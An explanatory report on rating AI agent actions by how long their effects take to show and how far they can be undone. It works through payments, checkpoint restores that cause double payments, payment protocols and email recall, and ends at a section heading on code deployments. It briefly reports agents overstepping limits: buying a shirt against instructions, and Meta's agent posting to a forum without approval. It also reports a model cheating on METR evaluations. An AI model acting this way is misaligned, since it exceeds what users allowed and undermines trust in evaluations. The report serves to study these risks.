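# Rating AI agent actions by the delay before their effects show and by how far they can be undone

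## What the two ratings measure

An AI agent is a language model that can use other software to take actions, such as sending a message, moving a file or changing an account setting. Rating these actions beforehand can help people decide how much freedom to give an agent. Two ratings bear on what happens after a mistake. The first is the delay before anyone could see what the action did, and the second is how far anyone could undo it.

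Suppose a small company asks an agent to trim its bills, and the agent switches off automatic renewal for a web address that looks unused. Everything works as before for six weeks, until the registration lapses and the company's booking page disappears. The company could have switched renewal back on at no cost before that day, but now it has to buy the address back, if nobody else has taken it.

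From here on, an *action* is one step by which an agent changes something outside itself. It is usually a single *tool call*, which is a request from the language model to run a program or service, including the details (called arguments) that the model supplies. In the example, the arguments are the web address and the new setting. An *effect* is anything that changes because of the action, including what other people and programs do as a result. One action can have several effects at different times. In the example, the setting changed at once and the page vanished after six weeks. *Reversibility* is how far someone can put things back afterwards.

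### Who could see the effect, and who did

The *time to observable effect* runs from an action until someone able to respond could see its consequence. Its length depends on who is observing. The agent in the example receives a confirmation within a second, and may learn nothing more if its session ends there. Its user could open the account settings that afternoon and find renewal switched off. A customer, the person the mistake hurts, can see nothing until week six. An auditor who reviews account changes every quarter might find the change before or after the page disappears, depending on when the review falls.

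The delay for the same tool call can be a few seconds or six weeks, depending on which effect is measured and who observes it. Requiring that the observer be "able to respond" narrows the choice a little (a customer can complain but cannot renew the address) but does not settle it. A rating of "six weeks" is therefore incomplete unless the effect and the observer are recorded with it.

The *time to notice* is the time between when an effect becomes visible and when someone sees it and recognises it as a problem. In the example, the settings page showed the change from the first minute, but nobody looked at it. A manager who did look might see that renewal was off and assume this was one of the savings the agent was asked to find.

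The two delays are worth separating because they have different causes. The first depends mostly on the system, for example on when registrations expire or when a monthly report runs. The second depends on who is watching and how well they understand what they see, so a company can shorten it with an alert or a weekly review without changing the system.

### Four classes of action

Reversibility has a much better developed vocabulary than delay. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's situation into two layers. One is the agent's own context, meaning the text it is working from, which a program can always roll back by cutting off the end. The other is the state of the outside world, which is harder. They sort actions by what they do to that second layer, and with one change of name their classes are these:

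- *Read-only*: nothing outside the agent changes. The agent opens a file and reads it.
- *Reversible*: someone can undo the action so that the earlier state returns exactly. The agent creates a file, which it can delete again.
- *Compensable*: no exact undo exists, but a later action leaves an acceptable result at some cost. The agent books a ticket, which the traveller can cancel for a fee.
- *Irreversible*: neither exact reversal nor acceptable compensation is available. The agent deletes the only copy of some data.

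The renamed class is the first one, which Zhai and colleagues call "idempotent". An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Deleting a file meets that definition but does not belong in the harmless class. Their written definition, that the action leaves the outside world unchanged, is safer. Strictly, a pure read is not an action in the sense given above, but the scheme needs to include it because agents read so often and because some calls that look like reads are not. For example, an agent fetching a web page can put a customer's name in the address it requests, which reveals the name to the site's owner.

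A *disclosure* delivers information to someone who then knows it, whatever happens to the stored copy. Disclosures are hard to classify. The paper treats a sent email as a compensable action because a correction can follow it. This is fair for a wrong meeting time but much less convincing for an email that contained everyone's salary. The class therefore depends on the action's effect, and the tool's name is only a rough guide to it.

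Zhai and colleagues trace the scheme to the saga, a pattern that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987 for long database transactions that would otherwise hold up other work. A saga splits the transaction into short steps, and the programmer writes a compensating transaction for each one, such as canceling a flight that was booked or refunding a card that was charged. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensations for the third, second and first. A refund returns the customer's money but leaves both the charge and the refund on the bank statement, so cases like this lie on the boundary between compensable and reversible.

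A step's class determines what an agent must do if the user changes the instructions halfway through a task and the finished step no longer fits. A read-only step leaves nothing to undo, and a reversible one requires only running its inverse. A compensable step carries an overhead that no planning can avoid once the agent has taken it, and an irreversible one makes the new instructions impossible to satisfy in full. Zhai and colleagues sum this up as "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". The proof is short because each case follows directly from the definition of its class, so the result is mainly a reminder of where to look for improvement. For example, a mail service that holds messages for a minute before delivery makes it possible to recall an email, whereas a more capable model still cannot recall one that has been delivered.

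Their experiments used the classes in 1,008 runs, in which agents built on the model DeepSeek-V3 carried out simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, while a user changed the request midway. One method went back only as far as the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicted with the new request. It matched the quality of starting from scratch and discarded 14.6 times fewer steps. However, the tools came already labeled with their classes. Assigning those labels is a large part of the difficulty with real tools, and other studies address it.

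The same paper also scores whole tasks by the share of the available tools that are read-only or reversible. A task with three such tools and one that permanently deletes records scores 0.75. The score is easy to compute before the agent starts, but it counts tools, not calls, so it is the same whether the agent deletes one record or four hundred. The paper infers that at least a quarter of the steps in such a task would, on average, have unavoidable negative effects, which assumes that the agent spreads its calls evenly over its tools. The share would be lower for an agent that mostly reads and occasionally deletes, and higher for one on a clean-up job.

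### The undo window

These definitions don't account for time, but whether an action can be reversed often depends on how long ago it happened. A file in a recycle bin that empties after 30 days can be recovered on day 3 but not on day 31. The paper's example of an irreversible payment is a *settled* transaction, which implies that the payment was in a different class before it settled. The *undo window* is the period after an action during which someone can still reverse it.

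Two of the delays that eat into this window have names already. The third is the *response time*, from noticing a problem to completing the reversal or repair. People can undo a mistake in practice only if all three fit inside the window together:

time to observable effect + time to notice + response time ≤ undo window

The inequality is this report's own way of tracking the cases that follow, not a published result. In an invented example, an agent deletes a folder of supplier records. Two days later, a scheduled report that draws on the folder comes out with blank columns. The report sits in an inbox for five days before someone reads it and realises that the blanks are a fault. Finding and restoring the folder takes one more day, for a total of eight days. If the storage service keeps deleted folders for 30 days, the company gets its records back with 22 days to spare. If it keeps them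 for seven, the records are lost, even though the effect was visible on day two and the repair would have taken only a day. Reading the report two days sooner would have left enough time to restore them.

The web address is a harder case. The mistake can be undone for free only until the day the registration lapses, which is also the first day a customer could see anything wrong. For people watching the booking page, the time to observable effect is as long as the free undo period, so they would notice too late however alert they were. Someone watching the account settings had six weeks to notice. A different observer can therefore catch a mistake in time even when its harm would appear too late.

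The same calculation applies to compensable actions, with the deadline for compensation (such as the last day to cancel a booking for a fee) replacing the undo window. An irreversible action has a window of zero, so even an immediate response can't undo it.

Meeting the deadline restores the earlier state, but it does not undo the harm the mistake caused in the meantime. If a supplier's invoice goes missing for a week and the folder is then restored, the supplier may still be paid late. Each of the three delays in the sum also varies. If people usually notice a fault within 5 days but occasionally take 40, a 30-day window looks long enough on average but is too short when they take 40.

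### Task duration and the time horizon

Both ratings are separate from *task duration*, which is how long the work takes either a skilled person or the agent. Going through a company's bills might take a person an afternoon and an agent ten minutes. Both figures cover the whole task, which can contain hundreds of actions, while the delays described above start from a single action and mostly run after the work is over. A later section compares cases to explain why task duration and these delays differ so often.

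Duration needs defining here because the best-known measure of what AI agents can do is given in hours and minutes, and readers easily mistake it for a measure of something else. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure as the *time horizon*. An AI system's time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that the system is predicted to complete with a 50% success rate.

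The study began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Picking out which of four files is a shell script, for example, takes three seconds. The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, collecting more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. They set the duration of most tasks at the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a single very slow attempt does not dominate. For the other 21 tasks, they relied on researchers' estimates. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure.

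The last step is to fit a curve for each agent. If *t* is the human duration of a task, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where the fit chooses *h* and β to match the agent's record as well as possible. When *t* equals *h* the fraction is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models in the 2025 paper, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If β were exactly 1, that curve would give o3 an 80% chance on a task of 27.5 minutes and a 20% chance on one of 440 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.8 and 1.

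METR (2026) reported that, until March 2026, its regression had mistakenly included a penalty term that pulled the estimates away from the best fit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned the shape of the curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. A refit on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems showed that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for an AI than 2-minute tasks, so raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

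METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes agents as typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

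Even human completion time depends on who does the task. On a small set of METR's own code fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The published time horizons are closer to contractors' times than to maintainers'.

The curve also doesn't show where in a task an agent goes wrong. It compares short tasks with long ones, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of this form can rule out a risk of failure that rises during a task. The curve is even less able to show how long after the work anyone would discover the failure.

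The current time horizon is hard to measure because METR is running out of sufficiently long tasks. Kwa and colleagues found horizons doubling about every seven months, and by May 2026 METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the result depended heavily on how runs in which the model cheated were scored. Counting those runs as failures gave 11.3 hours and counting them as successes gave more than 270, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval that R&D World reported as 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The lowest is probably the most sensible to quote, along with its scoring rule, because it is the only one within the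 range METR considers reliable. The difficulty persisted in November, when METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

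## Payments

An agent can pay a bill with a single tool call, but several organisations then handle the money, and each sees a different part of what happened. Suppose a US household lets an agent pay its bills. A plumber emails a $900 invoice and, a week later, emails it again as a reminder. The agent mistakes the reminder for a new bill and pays both by credit card.

### From authorisation to reconciliation

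*Authorisation* takes a second or two. The plumber's payment processor asks the bank that issued the card to approve the charge. The bank checks the credit limit, looks for signs of fraud and reserves $900. It can see the payee, the amount and the time, but not the invoice, so it can't tell whether a second payment is a duplicate or is for another job. The household can already see the pending charge in its banking app. If the plumber cancels at this point, the reservation lapses and no money moves.

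*Clearing* usually follows within a day or two. The processor submits the final amount, the card network calculates what each bank owes, and the charge on the household's account changes from pending to posted. After that, correcting a mistake requires a refund or a dispute.

At *settlement*, the banks pay each other and the plumber receives the money, often one to three business days after the purchase. The plumber may see only a lump sum covering several customers. The household has not paid anything yet, because its card bill arrives later.

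*Reconciliation* means checking payments against what was owed. The household does this, if at all, when it reads its monthly statement, and the plumber does it when matching deposits to invoices. This is usually the first time anyone sees the payment and the reason for it together, and the duplicate is hard to recognise without both.

A payment to the wrong payee can go unnoticed even after reconciliation. Suppose a fraudster posing as the plumber emails new bank details, and the agent sends $900 to that account. The household's records match, with one invoice and one payment of the right amount. Only the plumber could see that the money is missing, and may not check until the invoice is overdue, perhaps 30 days later.

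Using an agent also spreads the evidence across more parties. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an agent that is told to find a shirt for under $30 without buying it, and buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the customer's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records can be accurate without any of them linking the charge to the instruction. The retailer may have accepted an access token that the customer approved weeks earlier, and the agent's provider never shared the limit on this task.

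### Five routes for the same $900

The table compares five other ways the agent could have sent the money, using US rules for the first four. Regulation Z is the federal rule on consumer credit, and Regulation E is the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. ACH is the network that carries ordinary bank debits, under the rules of Nacha, an industry body. Fedwire and FedNow are the Federal Reserve's services for wires and instant payments, and the Uniform Commercial Code is the state law that covers cancelling a wire. These rules set deadlines for complaints but don't measure how long people take to notice mistakes, so the column on noticing estimates this from when each record becomes available.

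| Route | When the money moves | When an error is likely to be noticed | Undo window | Who must consent to a reversal | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card (US consumer) | The issuer reserves it in seconds; the banks settle in one to three business days | The same day with alerts on, otherwise at the monthly statement | 60 days from the first statement showing the error (Regulation Z); card networks allow many disputes for about 120 days | The card issuer; the payee can contest the dispute | Time, and the sum itself if the payee wins |
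| Bank debit (US, ACH) | The same day to two banking days later | At the next look at the account, or the monthly statement | 60 days from the statement for a consumer reporting an error (Regulation E); generally two banking days for a business returning an unauthorised debit (Nacha) | The payer's bank | Use of the money meanwhile, and any overdraft fees |
| Wire (US, Fedwire) | Within minutes during operating hours | The same day if someone checks with the payee, otherwise at reconciliation | None as of right once the payee's bank has accepted it (Uniform Commercial Code) | The payee's bank and, in practice, the payee | Up to the full amount, plus legal costs |
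| Instant payment (US, FedNow) | In seconds, at any hour | Within minutes with alerts on, otherwise at reconciliation | None; the payer's bank can only ask for a return | The payee, through the payee's bank | Up to the full amount |
| Cryptocurrency (Bitcoin, no national scheme) | At the first confirmation, after about ten minutes on average | Within minutes for someone watching the ledger, otherwise when the payee complains | None after confirmation; before it, the sender can sometimes replace the transfer | Whoever controls the receiving address | Up to the full amount, plus the network fee |

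In the euro area, a consumer can reclaim an authorised direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason, and an unauthorised one within 13 months. The UK's Direct Debit Guarantee promises a refund of any debit taken in error, with no time limit for claims.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. Regulation Z lets credit card customers dispute goods or services that did not arrive as agreed. For debit cards, Regulation E deals mainly with unauthorised and incorrect transfers, and its definition of "unauthorized" generally excludes transfers by someone the customer gave the card or login to. The drafters wrote that exclusion with people in mind, but a bank could argue that it also covers an AI agent.

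### Refunds and recovered money

A right to a refund is a claim on somebody, often a bank, while recovering the money means getting it back from whoever received it. One is possible without the other. If a card customer wins a dispute against a merchant that has since gone out of business, the merchant's bank usually bears the loss and the customer keeps the refund.

The UK has gone further for fraud. Since October 2024, banks there have had to reimburse consumers tricked by fraudsters into sending an instant payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, even if the fraudster has already emptied the account. The rule does not cover honest mistakes. If the agent got an account number wrong, the bank would only have to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. It is less clear whether the rule applies when the fraudster deceives the agent and the customer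 never sees the message.

A payer who wires money by mistake can have a legal right to it and still not get it back promptly. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but wired them roughly $900 million. It noticed by the next day and asked for the money back, but some lenders kept about $500 million. A US district court sided with those lenders in 2021. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022, establishing Citibank's right to the money more than two years after the transfer.

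### One amount, two ratings

The undo-window relation from the first section shows how much the route matters. Take the duplicate card payment, in a household that relies on its statements. The issuer sends the statement on day 20. Someone reads it on day 27, spots two charges of $900 and writes to dispute one of them, and the issuer receives the letter two days later. Regulation Z allows 60 days from the statement, so the deadline is day 80:

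20 + 7 + 2 = 29 days ≤ 80 days

The household meets the deadline with 51 days to spare. The dispute only has to reach the issuer by the deadline, so the household loses nothing if the issuer then takes up to two billing cycles to decide, as it may. The 60 days start when the statement goes out, so a late statement delays the discovery without shortening the time to complain.

Now suppose the agent sends the second $900 through FedNow. The household's phone shows an alert within seconds, and somebody reads it ten minutes later and calls the bank at once. The payment was final as soon as it went through, so the undo window is zero:

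a few seconds + 10 minutes + the phone call > 0

The effects of the instant transfer show much sooner and are much harder to undo. An honest plumber will probably return the surplus, which in practice offsets the overpayment, but a stranger may not. The rating therefore depends on who receives the money as well as how it is sent.

"Payment" and "settled payment" are both too broad to rate as single categories. Zhai and colleagues class settled payments as irreversible, which is true of most wires, but a card payment settles between the banks within days and can still be disputed for weeks afterwards. Other broad categories call for similar caution, including automated trading, which a language model scored as low risk and which a later section covers.

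One remedy is to rate the call together with its arguments. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose records for agent tools that can include an undo window and rules that depend on the arguments. A payment tool could then have one class for cards and another for wires. They also warn that a nominal refund does not show that all the consequences are bounded. If the extra $900 overdraws the household's account and the rent payment bounces, a refund does not remove the late fee. A reviewer who checked 150 of their tool ratings left two undecided for lack of evidence, and both were for financial actions, namely setting up a recipient on the payment service Stripe and converting currency.

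### Paying twice after a restored checkpoint

An agent can also pay the same invoice twice. Many agent frameworks, the software for building and running agents, save *checkpoints*. These are copies of the agent's state from which it can resume after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint rewinds the agent's record of what it has done but not the bank's records. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) produced a double payment this way on LangGraph, one of these frameworks. They point out that even a checkpoint covering every part of the agent does not include payment systems.

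*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference, and the bank accepts the transfer. To confirm receipt, the agent then calls a service that Bob runs, and the service's malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent, with no record of having paid, sends $500 again. Bob ends up with $1,000, and he may have caused the crash on purpose.

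The standard defence against duplicate payments is for the caller to attach a unique key to each request, so that the payment service can ignore a second request with the same key. This works for ordinary programs because a retry repeats the original request exactly. A language model writes the request again from scratch, and in the example it makes up a new reference, so the bank treats it as a new payment. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't reliably prevent this, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a key computed from the request can also fail, because the retry may differ in content and form.

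Zheng and colleagues tested whether a restore can cause double payments, using the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that checked for repeated references. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The test was too small and artificial to show how often double payments occur in practice, but the contrast is strong evidence that the restore causes them. They are also slow to notice, because each payment has its own reference and looks legitimate by itself.

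Part of the problem is independent of language models. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks using scripted steps and no model, and each behaved differently. LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated completed work after a crash but not after a pause for human approval. CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. Khan also had several processes resume the same paused run at once. In 36 of 40 test conditions, every process carried out the approved action, so a single approval could have released several payments.

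Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called ACRFence, which would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally change between runs, such as reference numbers, and check those that express intent, such as the recipient and the amount. If the call repeats a logged payment, ACRFence would return the saved response and send nothing to the bank. If the recipient has changed, ACRFence would block the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the work.

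The design also covers spent approvals, which a restore can make usable again. In the experiments, a one-time approval token worked again in both attempts when the server checked only its signature. A server that kept a list of spent tokens rejected every reuse.

Zheng and colleagues have not yet implemented ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the model that does the comparing could misclassify a call or be manipulated by an attack. The log would also need to record each request before it is sent, since a crash can happen after the bank accepts a payment but before its reply arrives. A simpler partial fix is to have ordinary code build the key from the payee and the invoice number, so that the key is the same after every restore. This would also catch the plumber's reminder if both copies carry the same invoice number.

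### What the agent payment protocols specify

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and work to standardise it continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for online authentication. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on *mandates*, digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay.

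If the user is present, they approve the finished basket on a screen that no language model controls. If the user will be away, they sign a set of limits beforehand, and the agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then use ordinary code to check that the purchase is within those limits.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists limits that a user can set, including a price range, permitted payees, a range of dates, a number of repeat payments and a total budget. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from manipulating the model, so they use these limits to cap the damage. How well this works depends on which limits the user sets. The duplicate $900 payment goes to a permitted payee and falls within a price range of up to $1,000, so neither of those limits would catch it. A limit on the number of payments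 or on the total budget could prevent it.

AP2 also has a rule against double spending. Once an agent has used a set of limits for one purchase, it must not use them for another until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. The agent's language model must not be able to alter these receipts. AP2 allows payment companies to refuse overlapping mandates but does not require it. Restoring a checkpoint could therefore allow double spending if it rewound the agent's list of used mandates, so that list belongs outside the checkpoint.

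The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe launched in the same month as AP2, sets limits in a similar way. The agent receives a payment token that works for one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time. The merchant handles refunds as it would for any other order.

In a dispute, AP2's signed mandates and receipts can show what the user approved and what each company saw, which would help the customer with the unwanted shirt. The specification does not cover how to resolve the dispute or how long to keep the records. AP2's published samples include card payments and x402, a protocol for paying in digital currency, so two purchases with equally good mandates can have very different undo windows.

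Who should pay when an agent exceeds its instructions is still unsettled. At the conference that PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the retailer's and payment service's records.

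## Emails and other messages

Nobody can take back what a reader has learned from an email, whereas a bank can send money back. Suppose a small furniture maker lets an agent email its customers. On Monday morning, the agent sends a customer named Priya a reminder that her showroom appointment on Thursday is at 3 p.m., when it is actually at 2 p.m.

### From the send command to the reply

The agent's tool call hands the message to the company's mail service, which may hold it briefly before sending it. Gmail users can set this delay to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, and clicking "Undo" within that time cancels the email (Google, *Send or unsend Gmail messages*). According to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*, Gmail offers no other way to recall a message.

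Gmail's "Undo Send" is misleadingly named, because it works by delaying the send, as Ask Leo!'s *How Does "Undo Send" Work?* explains. If someone cancels during the delay, the recipient never receives the email, but after that it is as hard to take back as an email sent without a delay. Recording a 30-second undo window for Gmail therefore gives the wrong impression, because those 30 seconds pass before the email is sent and it can't be undone once delivered.

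Thirty seconds to undo a sent email helps a person who spots a mistake while clicking Send. It rarely helps someone supervising an agent, who would have to open the message, read it and check the time it gives against the calendar. Google also describes the Undo button only for the browser and app versions of Gmail, so a company whose agent sends mail through a programming interface may not have it. The company could build a longer hold, for example by having the agent save drafts that go out an hour later. That would give someone time to check each message, but it would also delay urgent ones.

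Some services can also delete a message after delivery. Outlook's recall feature does this for mailboxes on Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, Outlook sends each recipient a recall request, which Microsoft's servers intercept before permanently deleting the original message from the mailbox. The servers retry for up to 24 hours and, by default, delete even messages that the recipient has already read. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) reported an average success rate of over 90%, compared with 40% for an older method that required the recipient to have Outlook for Windows open.

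"Success" here means only that the servers deleted the copy in the mailbox. Copies that a recipient has forwarded, by hand or through an inbox rule, remain. Until recently the feature also worked only within the sender's own organisation. In August 2026, Microsoft began extending it to other organisations on Microsoft 365, but recall between organisations is off by default, according to Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026). The receiving organisation has to switch it on and put the sender's organisation on a list of trusted ones. Priya keeps the email because she uses Gmail, and the sender can do nothing about a message delivered to Gmail or Proton, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) points out.

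Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) gives a default time limit of 365 days for recalling a message, which an administrator can change to anything from 5 minutes to 10 years. This shouldn't be entered as a 365-day undo window, because it limits only how long the sender can delete a copy. Recalling a message that nobody has opened comes close to reversing the send. But a recall can also succeed after someone has opened the message, and recipients aren't notified of the recall unless an administrator has turned notices on.

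### Arriving, learning and acting

The reminder has three effects, each with its own delay. It arrives in Priya's inbox within seconds. She learns the wrong time when she reads it, perhaps at lunch. On Thursday she acts on it and turns up an hour late. The company can immediately see in its sent folder that the email went out and what it said. It normally can't tell when she reads the email, and it sees her act on it only when she misses the appointment.

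A reply is often the first sign that someone has read a message. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, measured reply times among about 2 million Yahoo Mail users. The most common reply time was two minutes. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day. The mean was 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours, because a few replies took extremely long. Replies took longer when messages arrived at night or at the weekend.

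People read an email before they answer it, so these reply times are upper limits on the delay before the repliers read the message. The times suggest that a recall an hour after sending will often come too late. However, the study covered only pairs of people who had each sent the other at least five replies, and it timed only messages that got an answer. Priya barely knows the company and may be slower. The data are also more than a decade old.

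The lack of a reply is weak evidence that a message did no harm. Kooti and colleagues found that people who receive more email in a day answer a smaller share of it, though no more slowly. An agent that sends a lot of email may therefore get fewer corrections from recipients. Even a reply may not expose a mistake, because someone given the wrong meeting time has no reason to doubt it and might just write "See you at three."

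An agent at Meta caused harm through a message in March 2026. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had asked on an internal forum. The agent was meant to show its answer only to the engineer, but it posted the answer on the forum without approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and as a result Meta employees could see company and user data they had no permission to view for almost two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

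The main facts are well supported, since The Information first reported the story from internal communications and an incident report, and Meta confirmed it. Meta also said that no user data was mishandled. The agent's post was not the whole cause, as Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reported that Meta's internal report listed further, unspecified problems. The article also cited a source who knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

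The agent's forum post was an action, even though the worst effect came through a person and Meta's spokesperson said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question." Anyone with the right access could have deleted the post in seconds. Deleting it before the employee followed the advice would have prevented the exposure, but it would have had no effect afterwards. The two hours are how long the exposure lasted, not the delay between the post and the first harm.

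### Three ratings for a sent email

Three groups of researchers have rated sent emails differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used a language model to rate individual tool calls, gives "sending an email to a customer" as its example of an irreversible action. Waghmare and Sufi also class an email to a customer as irreversible, putting it in R4, the highest of their five classes.

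They agree that a delivered email cannot be undone exactly. They disagree about which state someone would have to restore, and whether anything less than exact restoration counts as undoing it.

Zhai and colleagues judge compensation by the state of the outside world under the user's current instructions. It succeeds if it leaves that world "acceptable under the new specification." The furniture maker wants Priya to know the right time, so a correction that reaches her is enough, even though the first email is still in her inbox. This test is weak because it considers only the user's wishes, so a correction can satisfy the company and still leave the customer worse off.

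Anthropic's example makes most sense if undoing a call means restoring the state just before it, when the customer had not received the email. The model rated each call separately, so a later correction would be another call with its own rating and would probably not count as undoing the first.

Waghmare and Sufi include what other people have received. They set three conditions for exact restoration:

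- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person or program the agent acts for can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An email to a customer fails the last condition on arrival, before anyone opens it. Although the scheme has a class for compensable actions, it puts intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the stored message. Companies that adopt the scheme can't lower this rating, though they can lower some others when they have a good backup.

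Under this rule, two actions that tell someone the same thing can get different ratings. If the agent emails Priya a new appointment time, the email is an intended delivery and belongs in R4. If the agent moves the appointment in a shared calendar and the calendar program automatically emails her, the notification is incidental, and Waghmare and Sufi would rate the action by how easily someone could restore the calendar entry. They acknowledge that the boundary between intended and incidental messages needs clearer guidance.

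### A wrong time, a salary list and a promise

The example of the wrong meeting time supports Zhai and colleagues' view. Sending a correction on Tuesday takes the company a minute and confuses Priya only briefly, so "compensable" describes the mistake well, but that rating holds only for a limited time. Suppose an employee spots the error on Thursday, 45 minutes before Priya would need to set out. A correction works only once she has read it, so the company's response time includes the wait for her to read it. Half of the replies that Kooti and colleagues timed took longer than 47 minutes, so phoning her would be safer. Once she has missed the appointment, the company can only apologise and offer another.

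Suppose the agent attaches the company's salary list to an email to a supplier. The company can ask the supplier to delete the file, and asking quickly may stop it spreading further. But the supplier's staff will still know what they have read, so the action is irreversible under all three approaches, including Zhai and colleagues' own definitions.

Any harm from the leak is also hard to see. The company could find the attachment in its sent folder within minutes, but it might not hear of any harm until months later, when an employee learns from the supplier what a colleague earns, or it might never hear of it. An alert for attachments from the personnel folder would help only if it stopped the email before delivery.

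Sending the list to the wrong colleague is harder to rate. If the company recalls the email before the colleague opens it, nothing has been disclosed. Under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, receipt by an outside party rules out exact restoration, but it isn't obvious whether a colleague is an outside party. Counting the colleague as one is reasonable for a rating made in advance, because the agent can't know whether the email will be recalled before it is opened.

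An unauthorised promise is harder to classify. Suppose the agent tells Priya she will get $400 back on a table, but nobody at the company has approved the refund. The company can honour the promise, which satisfies Priya at a known cost and so fits the ordinary meaning of compensable. It can also withdraw the promise, which may be acceptable if she reads the withdrawal before relying on the promise. If she has already spent the $400 on chairs, the withdrawal moves the loss to her, and she may be able to enforce the promise, depending on local law.

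A larger promise can also be harder to undo. An agent that offers the same $400 to 3,000 customers has committed the company to as much as $1.2 million. A small furniture maker could not pay that, and nothing less would satisfy the customers, so the same kind of email is then irreversible in practice. The company may also find out late, since customers have no reason to mention the offer until they claim it.

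But R4 is too strict for something as minor as a meeting time. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent should never take an R4 action on its own, so a person would have to approve every appointment reminder. Anthropic's results also suggest that this would be excessive, since the model rated a group of calls that sent meeting reminders at an average risk of only 1.7 out of 10.

As with payments, a company could set narrower rules using the arguments of the tool call. Appointment details sent to the customer who made the booking could go out without approval, while any email with an attachment from the personnel folder would need a person's approval. Ordinary code can check the recipient and attachments, which are separate fields, but a person or another language model has to read the body of the email to find a promise.

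## Code deployments

Companies routinely undo software changes because programmers keep every earlier version of their code. A company can often put last week's version back within minutes, but this doesn't undo what the newer version did while it was running.

Suppose a grocery delivery company lets an agent maintain its ordering software, which handles 20,000 orders a day. The agent rewrites the page where customers edit their profiles and submits the new code as a *pull request*, a proposal to change the main version of the code.

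### From merge to full release

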